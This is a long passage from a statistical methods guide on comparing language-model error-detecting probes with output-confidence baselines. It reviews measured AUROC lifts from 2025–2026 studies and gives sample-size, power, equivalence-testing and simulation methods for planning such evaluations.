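Chen and colleagues stress that a retrained model needs a new test set. If a researcher adjusts the penalty and tries again after a disappointing result, the old test set has helped select the model. Zeng and colleagues also advise against using a single split in small studies, because the result can depend heavily on which items land in which set. Researchers who study language models can often avoid this problem by generating more answers and grading them automatically, which is rarely possible in studies of patients.

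### When a likelihood-ratio test is better

Once the probe is frozen, its score is one number per item, so the researcher can fit the two logistic regressions on the test set itself and compare them with a likelihood-ratio test, which accounts for fitting one new weight. For independent items, this is the more powerful choice when the claim is only that the probe contains information missing from output confidence. It would not work with the probe's training items, where even random labels could produce a significant result, or with thousands of raw activations in place of the score.

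A significant result doesn't show that the lift is large enough to matter. Vickers and colleagues cite a prostate cancer study in which body mass index was a significant predictor (p = 0.001) but raised the AUROC only from 0.718 to 0.725. A significant result doesn't show that a combined detector with frozen weights would rank new answers better either, because this regression's weights come from the test items. So the researcher should also report the lift from the frozen classifiers, with its interval.

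The logistic regression assumes that the log-odds of an error change linearly with log-probability. If the true relationship is curved, a probe may improve the fit even when its score is only a nonlinear function of log-probability and adds no new information. Adding squared or spline terms for log-probability to both models reduces this risk. The ordinary likelihood-ratio test also assumes that items are independent. If the data include several answers to the same question, the probe's weight needs to be tested with standard errors clustered by question.

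### How much the seed matters

*SpanUQ* (2026) retrained its probes with five seeds and scored them all on the same text spans. The standard deviation of the AUROC across seeds was between 0.005 and 0.017, depending on the language model. Seeds can matter more when the test data differ from the training data. In *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026), after a change of task, one probe's score had a standard deviation of 0.10 across seeds on a single dataset and 0.05 when averaged over three datasets. That score measures how well the probe rejects errors and is not an AUROC.

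Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, worked out how large a difference must be before it exceeds this kind of noise. Sparse autoencoders are networks that re-express a model's activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Chanin ran a suite of benchmarks five times on the same autoencoder, changing only the seed, and calculated the standard deviation s of each score. The difference between two single-seed scores has a standard deviation of s√2. Since s itself comes from only five runs, the multiplier comes from Student's t distribution with four degrees of freedom:

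minimum reliable difference = 2.78 × √2 × s ≈ 3.93s

For a test that trains a probe on one autoencoder feature, s was 0.009 and the minimum reliable difference was 0.035. A version with 113 datasets instead of five reduced the minimum reliable difference to 0.004. A benchmark that removes 50 features and measures the damage to probes had a mean score of 0.094 and a minimum reliable difference of 0.083, so a single run was almost useless for detecting small improvements.

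Averaging S seeds for each method lowers the threshold to t × s × √(2/S), where t has 2S − 2 degrees of freedom. This gives 2.27s for three seeds and 1.46s for five. Chanin gives 1.6s and 1.0s, which do not follow from the formula. For the largest standard deviation in *SpanUQ*, the single-seed threshold for comparing two probes is 0.067. When a probe is compared with a fixed confidence score, only the probe varies, so the factor of √2 is removed and the threshold is 0.047.

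These thresholds account only for variation across seeds. *LLM Router* (2026), which uses activations to choose between language models, reports the spread over ten training seeds separately from a bootstrap of the test queries with the predictions held fixed. For a claim about newly trained probes, the two variances should be added. In the study by Subhnil and colleagues, adding the probe to text features for the 8-billion-parameter model gained 0.041, with an interval from 0.037 to 0.045. But the probe's own AUROC had a standard deviation of 0.008, apparently across seeds. If the gain varies as much, an interval for one new training run would be about four times as wide, from roughly 0.02 to 0.06.

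Seed variation can also be the wrong thing to report. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) trains 100 probes with different seeds and keeps the one with the lowest validation loss. Its intervals for probes show how the result might change with another 100 seeds, but its intervals for the language models it compares them with show the noise from a finite test set, so the two cannot be compared directly. Anyone deploying the selected probe needs a paired interval over test items, because that probe's seed will not change.

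## How large the measured lifts have been

A researcher needs a realistic guess at the lift to decide how many answers to label. Studies from 2025 and 2026 report lifts from slightly below zero to 0.45. Much of that spread seems to come from which baseline the studies used and which answers they counted.

### The measurements

In four of the studies, the task was to predict whether an answer was wrong. In *Confidently Wrong*, Wang (2026) asked three models with 8 or 9 billion parameters questions about company filings and used a program to grade the numerical answers. Subhnil and colleagues used attempts at 35,854 hard maths problems. *A Heckler in the Hidden State* compared passing and failing programs for the same coding task, mostly with diffusion language models, which revise a whole draft over several steps instead of writing it from left to right. Cho and colleagues gave models ready-made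 right and wrong answers to read, including answers to TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions.

The probes in two other studies had different targets. Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, had a model answer trivia questions, judge its own answers and then try again. Their probes predicted the model's verdict and whether the second attempt would succeed. Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026), in *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, planted wrong intermediate results in chains of arithmetic and trained a probe to detect them.

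In the table, a raw baseline is a single score used without fitting. The number of positives is in brackets where the studies report it or it can be calculated from their percentages.

| Study and target | Model | Items (positives) | Baseline | AUROC, baseline → probe | Lift | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang: wrong financial answer | Qwen3-8B | 6,105 (about 1,840) | fitted, output scores | 0.705 → 0.786 | +0.08 | above zero |
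| Wang: same | Gemma-2-9B | 6,110 (about 1,950) | fitted, output scores | 0.724 → 0.776 | +0.05 | above zero |
| Wang: same | Llama-3.1-8B | 6,114 (about 2,440) | fitted, output scores | 0.749 → 0.764 | +0.02 | 0.00 to 0.03 |
| Wang: same, confident answers only | Qwen3-8B | 2,503 (1,137) | best raw output score | 0.615 → 0.766 | +0.151 | 0.125 to 0.178 |
| Wang: same, confident answers only | Gemma-2-9B | 2,141 (861) | best raw output score | 0.624 → 0.755 | +0.131 | 0.101 to 0.160 |
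| Wang: same, confident answers only | Llama-3.1-8B | 1,085 (329) | best raw output score | 0.550 → 0.701 | +0.151 | 0.098 to 0.201 |
| Subhnil and colleagues: wrong maths answer | Qwen3-4B | 119,736 (23,837) | fitted, text features | 0.778 → 0.814 | +0.035 | 0.032 to 0.039 |
| Subhnil and colleagues: same | Qwen3-8B | 119,756 (20,590) | fitted, text features | 0.773 → 0.809 | +0.036 | 0.032 to 0.040 |
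| *A Heckler in the Hidden State*: failing program | DiffuCoder-7B | 95, from 19 problems | raw token entropy | 0.838 → 0.842 | +0.004 | none usable |
| *A Heckler in the Hidden State*: same | Qwen2.5-Coder | 448, from 56 problems | raw log-probability | 0.703 → 0.677 | −0.026 | none usable |
| Cho and colleagues: wrong answer, TruthfulQA | Qwen2-7B | 500 | raw P(True) | 0.477 → 0.929 | +0.452 | none |
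| Cho and colleagues: wrong answer, FEVER (fact checking) | Qwen2-7B | 500 | raw P(True) | 0.931 → 0.963 | +0.032 | none |
| Cho and colleagues: wrong answer, SciQ (science) | Qwen2-7B | 500 | raw P(True) | 0.952 → 0.967 | +0.015 | none |
| Cho and colleagues: wrong answer, CommonsenseQA | Qwen2-7B | 500 | raw P(True) | 0.925 → 0.914 | −0.011 | none |
| Kumaran and colleagues: model's own verdict | Gemma 3 27B | 7,227 (about 670) | fitted, behaviour | 0.908 → 0.986 | +0.078 | p < 0.001 |
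| Kumaran and colleagues: successful correction | Gemma 3 27B | 856 (about a third) | fitted, behaviour | 0.475 → 0.614 | +0.139 | p < 0.01 |
| Goel and colleagues: planted error | five model set-ups | 1,400 chains, 500 base problems | raw output scores | at most 0.70 → above 0.98 | above 0.28 | none |

### How much depends on the baseline

The four rows from Cho and colleagues show the effect of the baseline most clearly. All four use the same model and the same kind of detector, whose AUROC stays between 0.914 and 0.967. The lift ranges from −0.011 to 0.452 because P(True) works well on three question sets and fails on the fourth, TruthfulQA. TruthfulQA questions tend to draw confident wrong answers, so a confidence score is unlikely to work well there. Across four models, P(True), token entropy and semantic entropy scored 0.44 to 0.64 on TruthfulQA, while probes scored 0.80 to 0.94.

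None of those output scores was fitted, and the way a researcher computes a raw score can change the lift substantially. P(True) for Qwen2-7B scored 0.64 on TruthfulQA in one of the paper's comparisons and 0.477 in another, a difference that alone would change the lift by 0.16.

Obeso and colleagues also used raw baselines when they looked for invented names and citations in long answers. Their best probe for Llama-3.3-70B had an AUROC of about 0.90, against 0.71 for semantic entropy. For that probe, they also trained small adapter weights inside the language model, so the lift of 0.19 includes the benefit of labels and some fine-tuning.

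A lift can be small because the baseline leaves little room for improvement. On SciQ, P(True) already orders 95.2% of pairs correctly, and the probe's lift of 0.015 removes nearly a third of the remaining errors. Wang's lift of 0.08 for Qwen removes about 27% of the errors left by a much weaker baseline. By that measure the two probes improve on their baselines by about the same amount, but the lift on SciQ is much harder to detect. It is also less secure, because Cho and colleagues compressed the activations to eight different sizes, from 1 to 32 dimensions, and compared P(True) with the best result. The probe's AUROC on SciQ ranged from 0.942 to 0.967 across those sizes, and at three of them it was below P(True)'s 0.952.

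Even among fitted baselines, the type of classifier can determine whether a lift looks worthwhile. Subhnil and colleagues' probe beat gradient-boosted trees by less than their 0.05 minimum, but it would have beaten logistic regression on the same text features by 0.059 and 0.071. The probe scored nearly 120,000 attempts, so the intervals around its lead over the trees are only about 0.007 wide, and more data would not have changed that conclusion. The text features left out output confidence, and a baseline that used both could have reduced the lift further.

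A second task was to tell from a failed attempt whether the model could not solve the problem at all or had gone wrong partway through. This time, some of the twelve baselines included token log-probabilities. The probe read features from transcoders, which are separate networks that re-express part of a layer's computation as a very large number of mostly inactive features. It beat the strongest baseline by 0.049 on 1,722 problems with the smaller model and by 0.055 on 6,372 with the larger one. The same classifier on ordinary hidden states scored 0.580 and 0.646, which was 0.038 and 0.020 below the strongest baseline.

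The two comparisons in *A Heckler in the Hidden State* used raw confidence scores, yet the probe had almost no advantage. Unlike the other comparisons, these measure within-question AUROC, so the probe could not score higher by detecting which problems were hard. The lift of 0.004 for DiffuCoder is too small to interpret. Each of the 19 problems had five attempts, which give at most six pairs of a passing and a failing program, so reversing the ranking of one pair would change the average AUROC by at least 0.009. Choosing the layer on the test items probably inflates the probe's score as well. The bootstrap discarded repeated draws of the same problem, so the paper does not rely on the resulting intervals. With so few problems, the results are compatible with either a useful lift or none.

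The lift over a fitted baseline is not always small. Xi and colleagues measured lifts of 0.090 and 0.149 over fitted baselines on trivia questions, and Wang measured 0.08 for Qwen. The studies also differ in task, model and training data, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of the baseline. Comparisons within single studies are better evidence, and in those the lift changed a great deal when only the baseline or only the question set changed.

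### Restricting the data to confident answers

Wang's largest lifts come from confident answers, meaning those where all eight resampled answers agreed with the original. Between 15% and 23% of these answers were wrong, depending on the model. These errors are a serious problem because neither a reader nor an automatic filter has an obvious reason to doubt the answers.

Selecting these answers lowers the baseline by construction. Every answer in the subset has the same agreement score, so the AUROC of that score is exactly 0.5. Log-probability and P(True) still vary, but they are related to agreement, and the selection has removed many of the wrong answers that they would have caught. Here is what happened to the fitted baseline and the probe:

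| Model | Fitted baseline, all → confident | Probe, all → confident | Lift, all → confident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.705 → 0.646 | 0.786 → 0.766 | 0.08 → 0.120 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.724 → 0.646 | 0.776 → 0.755 | 0.05 → 0.109 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.749 → 0.540 | 0.764 → 0.701 | 0.02 → 0.161 |

The lift grew because the baseline got worse at finding errors by a larger amount than the probe, which did not improve in any of the three models. The main table's lifts of 0.131 to 0.151 are even larger for two of the models because they are measured against the best raw score instead of the fitted baseline.

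A lift among confident answers shows that the activations contain information about correctness that agreement does not capture, but it is a poor guide to how much better the probe ranks the whole set. Only 36% of Llama's answers were confident, and few of those were wrong. From Wang's percentages, about 7% of all pairs of a right and a wrong answer consist of two confident answers, so a lift of 0.161 on those pairs adds only about 0.011 to the overall AUROC. For Qwen the share is 57%, so the lift of 0.120 accounts for about 0.07 of the overall lift of 0.08.

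Among the remaining, less consistent answers, the probe's lift over the fitted baseline was 0.07 for Qwen and 0.02 for each of the other two models, whose intervals included zero. An operator who has to rank every answer gets the overall lift. When Wang simulated reviewers who could check a fifth of all answers, they caught 45% of Qwen's errors using the probe and 38% using the fitted baseline. For Llama, they caught 38% with either method.

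A subset also has fewer errors to learn from. On TAT-QA, a second set of financial questions, only 44 to 74 confident answers per model were wrong. The lifts over the best raw score were 0.058, 0.091 and 0.121, and only the interval for 0.091 excluded zero, with a lower bound of 0.002. On all 1,138 TAT-QA questions, the probe and the fitted baseline were indistinguishable, with differences of −0.003, −0.007 and 0.029.

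Some of the probe's advantage among confident answers may come from information about the questions. A probe that read only the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything, scored 0.70 to 0.73 on confident answers to the main question set, compared with 0.70 to 0.77 for the full probe. The baselines used no features of the question or the generated text, so a baseline that measured difficulty might have closed part of the gap. In a pilot with 800 questions, a probe on a randomly initialised copy of Qwen reached 0.625, which shows that surface features of the text predict errors to some extent.

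The same effect appears in the study by Kumaran and colleagues. Their baseline for predicting the model's verdict included whether the first answer was correct as a feature. When they looked only at wrong answers, that feature became constant, and the baseline fell from 0.908 to 0.715. The probe fell only from 0.986 to 0.958, so the lift rose from 0.078 to 0.243.

### Other targets, answers and labels

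A probe's lift for one target is a poor guide to its lift for another. The probe of Kumaran and colleagues predicted very accurately whether the model would reject its own answer, but an operator can find that out by asking the model. Predicting whether a second attempt will succeed is harder and more useful. For that target, the fitted baseline scored 0.475, worse than guessing, although the model's stated confidence alone scored 0.524 and the strength of its verdict scored 0.531. The probe's lift is 0.139 over the fitted baseline but only 0.083 over the better raw score. With Qwen 2.5 7B, the probe scored 0.774 against a baseline of 0.568, so the lift is not limited to one model, but its size varies a lot.

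Goel and colleagues report a lift for detecting planted errors but not for predicting wrong final answers. At the layer where their probe detected planted errors almost perfectly, it was close to chance at predicting which of those errors would make the final answer wrong. They also used raw output scores instead of fitting them to the labels. For one reasoning model, the highest token entropy in a chain had an AUROC of 0.308, which a fitted baseline would have raised to about 0.69 by reversing the score's direction. They did not compare the probe with a text classifier, although the wrong numbers appear in the text of the corrupted chains and a program that redid the arithmetic could find most of them.

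A detector's score also depends on whether the model wrote the answers. On CommonsenseQA, the detector of Cho and colleagues scored 0.957 on 242 supplied answers but 0.688 on 199 answers that the model had generated itself. They give no output confidence score for the generated answers, so the lift there could be larger or smaller than on supplied answers.

A probe can lose its lift when it is tested on a different task from the one it was trained on. When Wang trained the probe on one set of financial questions and tested it on the other, its AUROC fell by between 0.07 and 0.16, usually ending up below that of the output scores. These lifts are therefore useful for planning only if the training labels will come from the same task as the test items.

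Grading rules can also change a lift. Wang's grader accepted some answers that were right except for their units. Counting them as errors raised the lift among Llama's confident answers from 0.151 to 0.180. When Subhnil and colleagues dropped problems with possibly wrong labels from their second task, the lifts rose from 0.049 to 0.065 and from 0.055 to 0.083. Dropping these problems hurt the baselines more than the probe, perhaps because the wording of a question had helped the baselines predict grading mistakes.

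### Why published lifts are too large for planning

Researchers are more likely to write up a probe that beats output confidence than one that matches it, and more likely to put their best result in the abstract. This selection inflates published lifts even if every study is sound. A small study produces a significant lift only when chance has pushed the estimate up, so significant estimates from small studies are too high on average.

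The size of the inflation depends on the true lift δ and the standard error SE. If only positive lifts with z above 1.96 are published, then

average published lift = δ + SE × φ(c) / (1 − Φ(c)), with c = 1.96 − δ/SE

where φ is the standard normal density and Φ the probability that a standard normal variable falls below a given value. For a true lift of 0.03, this gives:

| Standard error of the lift | Chance of a significant positive lift | Average significant lift |
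|---|---|---|
| 0.0300 | 17% | 0.075 |
| 0.0150 | 52% | 0.042 |
| 0.0107 | 80% | 0.034 |
| 0.0075 | 98% | 0.030 |

With a standard error of 0.03, an estimate has to exceed 0.059 to be significant, which is almost twice the true lift. If a second researcher assumes the published lift of 0.075 is correct and plans for 80% power, the new study will have about a sixth of the items it needs, because the required number is inversely proportional to the square of the lift. Its actual power will be about 20%.

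Readers can't see the comparisons that researchers dropped, so the strength of this filter in probe studies is unknown, but it clearly isn't complete. *A Heckler in the Hidden State* reports a probe that lost to log-probability, and Wang reports the ties on TAT-QA. Subhnil and colleagues also trained a probe to find the step at which an attempt became unrecoverable, and it didn't beat a rule based only on length in any of ten runs.

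This kind of selection biases large studies least. The lift of 0.035 over text features is about 20 standard errors above zero, so it would have been significant in practically any repetition. Wang's lift of 0.091 on TAT-QA is much more likely to shrink, because its interval starts at 0.002. Choosing the best of many layers on the test data adds a separate upward bias, which a large test set reduces but does not remove. Wang avoided this bias by fixing the layer in advance, and slightly favored the baseline by using the test results to choose its best classifier.

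For a probe that has to beat a fitted baseline on all answers, the most relevant figures are Wang's six comparisons on the two question sets and Subhnil and colleagues' two comparisons. The measured lifts range from −0.007 to 0.081, with a median of about 0.03. Mishra and colleagues estimated a similar lift, 0.033, over token entropy. The eight comparisons share questions and models, so they are far from independent, and the lift on a new task could easily fall outside their range. Still, 0.03 is a safer planning value than the 0.15 found among confident answers or the 0.45 found on TruthfulQA.

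## Calculating how many items are needed

A study typically needs about 1,000 wrong answers and 1,000 right ones for an 80% chance of detecting a probe's true lift of 0.03 when both detectors have AUROCs near 0.75. The number can easily be half or twice that, depending on how similarly the two detectors rank the items and how often the model is wrong. A researcher can calculate it by choosing the smallest lift worth having, estimating the variance of the difference between the AUROCs, and solving for the number of items.

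### The smallest lift worth having

*Ready to ROC?*, a guide for psychologists by Riesthuis, Otgaar and Bücken (2025), recommends choosing the smallest effect of interest before collecting data, and basing it on costs and benefits instead of general labels such as "good" for an AUROC above 0.8. In an earlier survey of 239 experiments on eyewitness memory, Riesthuis and Otgaar found only 65 power analyses, of which they could fully reproduce three.

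It is hard to judge the value of a lift directly, but easier to judge how many more errors a detector would catch. Suppose that the scores of right and wrong answers both follow normal distributions with the same spread, and that an operator accepts false alarms on 10% of right answers:

| AUROC | Lift over 0.75 | Share of errors caught |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0 | 37% |
| 0.76 | 0.01 | 39% |
| 0.78 | 0.03 | 42% |
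| 0.80 | 0.05 | 46% |
| 0.85 | 0.10 | 57% |

An operator whose model gives 1,000 wrong answers a month would catch about 50 more of them with a lift of 0.03, and fewer than 20 more with a lift of 0.01. Whether that justifies running a probe depends on how serious a missed error is.

### From a lift to a number of items

In a two-sided test at the 5% level, a lift is significant if its estimate is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. Estimates vary around the true lift, and 80% of them are higher than the true lift minus 0.84 standard errors. The smallest true lift that an evaluation can detect with 80% power, called its minimum detectable lift, is therefore 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 standard errors. A smaller true lift can still produce a significant result, and one of 1.96 standard errors does so half the time.

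The standard error comes from the variances of the two AUROCs. Hanley and McNeil's formula for a single AUROC, A, contains the probabilities Q₁ and Q₂, which a researcher doesn't know before the study. They found that these depend mostly on A, whatever the distribution of the scores, and suggested two approximations:

Q₁ = A/(2 − A)  and  Q₂ = 2A²/(1 + A)

With m positives and n negatives, and without a term that becomes negligible in large samples, the variance is

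Var(A) ≈ (Q₂ − A²)/m + (Q₁ − A²)/n

For two detectors with similar AUROCs, the variance of the lift is 2(1 − r) times this, where r is the correlation between the two AUROC estimates. Setting the lift δ equal to 2.8 standard errors and using equal numbers of right and wrong answers gives

items per class = 7.85 × 2(1 − r) × (Q₁ + Q₂ − 2A²) / δ²

where 7.85 is the square of 2.8 before rounding. At an AUROC of 0.75, Q₁ is 0.600, Q₂ is 0.643 and the last bracket is 0.118. With r = 0.5 the factor 2(1 − r) is 1, so a lift of 0.03 needs 7.85 × 0.118/0.0009, or about 1,030 items per class. The total number of answers is twice that. The same calculation for other lifts and correlations gives these numbers per class:

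| True lift | r = 0 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.8 | r = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 185 | 93 | 37 | 19 |
| 0.05 | 740 | 370 | 148 | 74 |
| 0.03 | 2,060 | 1,030 | 411 | 206 |
| 0.02 | 4,630 | 2,310 | 925 | 463 |
| 0.01 | 18,500 | 9,250 | 3,700 | 1,850 |

Figures smaller than about 50 are too optimistic to use, because the normal approximation may fail in classes that small. Raising the power to 90% takes 34% more items. A researcher who tries several variants might test at the 1% level, which takes 49% more items.

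The number of items needed also depends on the AUROC. With r = 0.5, detecting a lift of 0.03 takes about 1,180 items per class around an AUROC of 0.70, 850 around 0.80 and 440 around 0.90. But lifts over a strong baseline are usually smaller, and detecting a lift of 0.01 around 0.90 takes about 3,990 items per class, nearly four times as many as a lift of 0.03 around 0.75.

The correlation r is the hardest input to guess. *Sample size and power analysis for ROC AUC differences in diagnostic tests* (Emir, Can and colleagues, 2026) tabulates sample sizes, calculated with commercial software, for comparing two medical tests on the same patients. Telling an AUROC of 0.80 from one of 0.82 takes 2,807 patients per class if the two tests' scores have a correlation of 0.3, 2,092 if it is 0.5 and 909 if it is 0.8. The software converts these correlations between scores into correlations between AUROCs,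 which are somewhat lower. Working backwards from the sample sizes, I get values of r near 0.26, 0.45 and 0.76. With r = 0.45, the formula above gives about 2,020 patients per class, close to the paper's 2,092.

Accuracy comparisons follow the same logic. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) compares ways of helping a model answer questions about videos, and it counts the questions that only one of two methods answers correctly. If these are a share p of the n questions, the minimum detectable difference in accuracy is roughly 2.8 × √(p/n). The share was 2.5% to 7.5% when the researchers inserted written evidence into the prompt. They therefore consider a 3.0-point gain from that method more informative than a 3.5-point gain from choosing different video frames, which changed more answers.

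Hanley and McNeil also published a table of sample sizes, but it is unsuitable for probes because it is for one-sided tests with a separate set of patients for each detector. For detectors with AUROCs of 0.825 and 0.90, it lists 176 patients per class for each detector. A two-sided test with both detectors on the same items and r = 0.5 would need about 100 per class.

All of these numbers are for frozen detectors and independent items. If each question has several answers, the total must be multiplied by the design effect. It should also allow for answers that can't be graded. Emir and colleagues similarly assume that 20% of patients drop out, which raises the number to recruit by 25%.

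### When errors are rare

Most benchmarks don't have equal numbers of right and wrong answers. The variance has one term that shrinks with the number of wrong answers and another that shrinks with the number of right ones, so a surplus of right answers cannot make up for a shortage of wrong ones. For a lift of 0.03 with AUROCs near 0.75 and r = 0.5:

| Share of answers that are wrong | Wrong answers needed | Right answers needed | Total |
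|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1,030 | 1,030 | 2,060 |
| 20% | 780 | 3,130 | 3,910 |
| 10% | 740 | 6,630 | 7,370 |
| 5% | 720 | 13,640 | 14,360 |
| 1% | 700 | 69,710 | 70,410 |

The researcher needs at least about 700 wrong answers, no matter how many right answers they add. A benchmark of 1,000 questions has a minimum detectable lift of 0.043 if half the answers are wrong, but 0.11 if only 5% are. Testing error detectors on a more accurate model therefore requires a larger benchmark. Emir and colleagues warn that formulas for balanced classes underestimate the sample size needed when classes are imbalanced.

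The approximations for Q₁ and Q₂ matter more here than with balanced classes, because they attribute about two thirds of the variance to the positives. If the scores were normal with equal spread, each class would contribute half, and the number of wrong answers needed in the 5% row would be about 530 instead of 720. The formula is therefore more likely to overestimate the data needed than to underestimate it when errors are rare, and the opposite is true when right answers are rare.

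A researcher with many right answers can save computation by scoring only some of them. The AUROC doesn't depend on the proportion of the two classes, so using a random subset of the right answers leaves its expected value unchanged. With 800 wrong answers, about 2,640 right ones would be enough to detect a lift of 0.03. At a 5% error rate, finding 800 wrong answers means grading about 16,000 answers, but the probe and the baseline need to score only 3,440 of them. This helps most when the baseline takes a lot of computation, such as agreement among twenty resamples. Harder questions would produce more errors, but the lift on them may differ from the lift on the questions users ask.

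### What 135 families can show

Mishra and colleagues compared detectors on 135 families of physics prompts, 70 of them positive, so the classes were almost balanced. The probe had an AUROC of 0.760 and the fitted entropy baseline 0.727, a lift of 0.033 with an interval from −0.074 to 0.141. The interval's width of 0.215 is 3.92 standard errors, so the standard error is about 0.055 and the minimum detectable lift is 0.15, more than four times the observed lift.

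Any published interval can be used in this way to plan a new study:

new number of items = old number × (2.8 × old standard error / δ)²

For a true lift of 0.033, this gives 135 × (0.154/0.033)², or about 2,900 families. The general formula with r = 0.5 would give only 1,730, because the two AUROCs in this study were much less correlated. I estimate r at about 0.15 from the reported interval and Hanley and McNeil's variances. Pairing therefore helped very little, perhaps because a probe with 3,584 weights and 134 training examples gives noisy scores.

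Adding hidden states to the combined baseline raised its AUROC by 0.067, with an interval from −0.001 to 0.137. The standard error is 0.035, and r is about 0.66, since both classifiers use the same nine measurements. If the true gain is 0.067, about 290 families would give 80% power to detect it. Mishra and colleagues give no interval for the smaller gain of 0.045 over entropy alone, but if the standard error is the same, detecting that gain with 80% power would take about 650 families.

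These projections are rough and probably too low. The reported layer is the best of 28, which tends to inflate the lift. The bootstrap also treats families as independent, although an audit found that 110 of the 155 families in the full set share templates with others, forming 34 clusters. If related families behave alike, the true standard error is larger, and new families from the same templates would add less information than the formula assumes. On the other hand, a study with 2,900 families could train the probe on far more than 134, which might increase the lift.

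The same calculation gives the minimum detectable lift of other studies:

| Comparison | Size | 95% interval for the lift | Minimum detectable lift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mishra and colleagues, probe against entropy | 135 families | −0.074 to 0.141 | 0.15 |
| Mishra and colleagues, hidden states added | 135 families | −0.001 to 0.137 | 0.10 |
| Kirin, second set of logic puzzles | 1,164 puzzles | −0.006 to 0.109 | 0.08 |
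| Wang, all answers by Llama-3.1-8B | 6,114 answers | 0.00 to 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Villuri and colleagues, 4-billion-parameter model | 1,200 trials | 0.001 to 0.019 | 0.013 |
| Subhnil and colleagues, Qwen3-4B | 119,736 attempts | 0.032 to 0.039 | 0.005 |

The number of items alone is a poor guide to how small a lift a study can detect. Kirin used about as many items as Villuri and colleagues, but Kirin's minimum detectable lift is about six times as large. The main reason is probably that both of Villuri and colleagues' detectors had AUROCs near 0.98.

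### Showing that there is no useful lift

Mishra and colleagues write that the probe "performs on par" with entropy, but they also say that their panel is too small to resolve differences of 0.03 to 0.05. The second statement is safer, because their interval is compatible with a probe that is much better than entropy and with one that is clearly worse. They also report that the probe had the higher AUROC in 72% of resamples, but this is weak evidence that the probe is better, since it corresponds to a two-sided p-value of about 0.55.

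To show that two detectors are about equally good, a researcher needs an equivalence test. The researcher first sets a margin, the largest difference that would not matter in practice. As Riesthuis and colleagues explain, the test succeeds if the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely between minus the margin and plus the margin. The interval is 90% because the method consists of two one-sided tests at the 5% level, one against each of those limits.

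For the comparison with entropy, the 90% interval runs from −0.057 to 0.123. To show equivalence with a margin of 0.03, it would have to fit between −0.03 and 0.03, so the test fails. The interval is so wide that the test would have failed whatever the estimate. With the same variance per family, a study would need over 1,200 families before the interval could fit. For an 80% chance of showing equivalence, it would need about 3,900 families if the true lift is zero and 6,300 if it is 0.01. If the true lift is 0.033, no amount of data will show equivalence, because the lift is larger than the margin.

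An operator deciding whether to install a probe can ask an easier question, which is whether the probe could beat entropy by 0.03 or more. How much worse it might be doesn't matter to them, so only the upper end of the 90% interval has to be below 0.03. This takes about 2,800 families if the true lift is zero.

Hanley and McNeil were less cautious, writing that if a study has adequate numbers and still finds no significant difference, it is reasonable to conclude that the difference it was designed to detect doesn't exist. That conclusion can be wrong even with 80% power. Suppose a study is designed to detect a lift of 0.03, so its standard error is 0.0107, and the estimate is 0.019. The result isn't significant, but the 95% interval runs from −0.002 to 0.040, so it doesn't rule out a lift of 0.03.

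A study can also use the margin to set a higher standard for a positive claim. In a minimum-effect test, the whole 95% interval has to be above the smallest lift worth having, not just above zero. The amount of data needed then depends on the distance between the true lift and that minimum. If the minimum is 0.02 and the true lift is 0.05, the distance is 0.03, so the study needs about 1,030 items per class instead of 370. If the true lift is exactly 0.02, the test will rarely succeed, however large the study.

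### Learning the variance from a pilot

A pilot study with the same model, questions and detectors can replace most of the guesswork. The researcher calculates each item's difference in placement value, as in DeLong's method, and takes the variance of these differences in each class. For balanced classes,

items per class = 7.85 × (variance among wrong answers + variance among right answers) / δ²

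In the eight-item example, the variances were 0.1042 and 0.0625, which would give about 520 items per class for a lift of 0.05. Eight items are far too few for a real pilot. Even with 100 per class and normally distributed differences, each variance estimate has a standard error of about 14%, so planning for more items than the formula gives is sensible. The pilot should train the probe on as many labels as the main study will, because more labels may change both the lift and r.

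Taking δ from the pilot as well is much riskier. If the true lift is 0.03 but the pilot's estimate is 0.05, the main study will have only 39% power. If the pilot's estimate is 0.01, the study will be nine times as large as it needs to be. *How Replicable Are Statistically Significant Findings?* (Vu and Faridani, 2026) notes that replications sized to detect the original estimate have less power on average than intended.

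They also estimated how often a significant finding would be significant again in a new study of the same size. For a finding with a p-value of 0.05, they put the probability between 10% and 25% in experimental economics, psychology and experimental social science. The probability would be 50% if the true effect equalled the original estimate, but selection for significance inflates these estimates, just as it inflates published lifts. Probe studies may differ from these fields, but the reasoning also applies to a pilot that a researcher follows up because its lift looked promising.

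Calculating power after the study, using the observed lift instead of the true one, adds nothing because, as Vu and Faridani explain, the result is just the p-value in another form. For Mishra and colleagues' comparison with entropy, this calculation would give a power of about 9%.

When researchers use a pilot to calculate sample size, they also have to count the right units. In the pilot for *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026), a study of language models that edit R code, the average improvement was 0.119, with a standard deviation of 0.309. From these figures, the standard formula for paired samples gave 55 pairs per model. The main study then ran 36 tasks 13 times each, but runs of the same task gave similar results, with design effects between 2.4 and 12.4. According to the paper, its power depends on the 36 tasks, a number that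 no calculation had determined. For one model, the minimum detectable effect was 34.9 percentage points, so even an estimate of 27.6 points was inconclusive.

### Simulating the study

The formulas cover whole AUROCs with independent items. For a clustered benchmark, a partial AUROC or the share of errors caught at a fixed false-alarm rate, it is often easier to simulate the study:

1. Choose the two AUROCs, the correlation between the detectors' scores, and the number of right and wrong answers.
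2. Draw pairs of scores from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and shift those of the wrong answers upwards. An AUROC of 0.75 requires a shift of 0.954, and 0.78 requires 1.092.
3. Run the planned test on the simulated scores and record whether the lift is significant.
4. Repeat at least 1,000 times. The share of significant results is the power.

With 1,000 repetitions and a true power of 80%, the estimated power will usually be within 2.5 percentage points of that value. To account for clustering, the simulation can add a random shift shared by all answers to the same question. The size of the shift can be estimated from a pilot. Running the simulation with a lift of zero shows whether the test keeps false positives near 5%.

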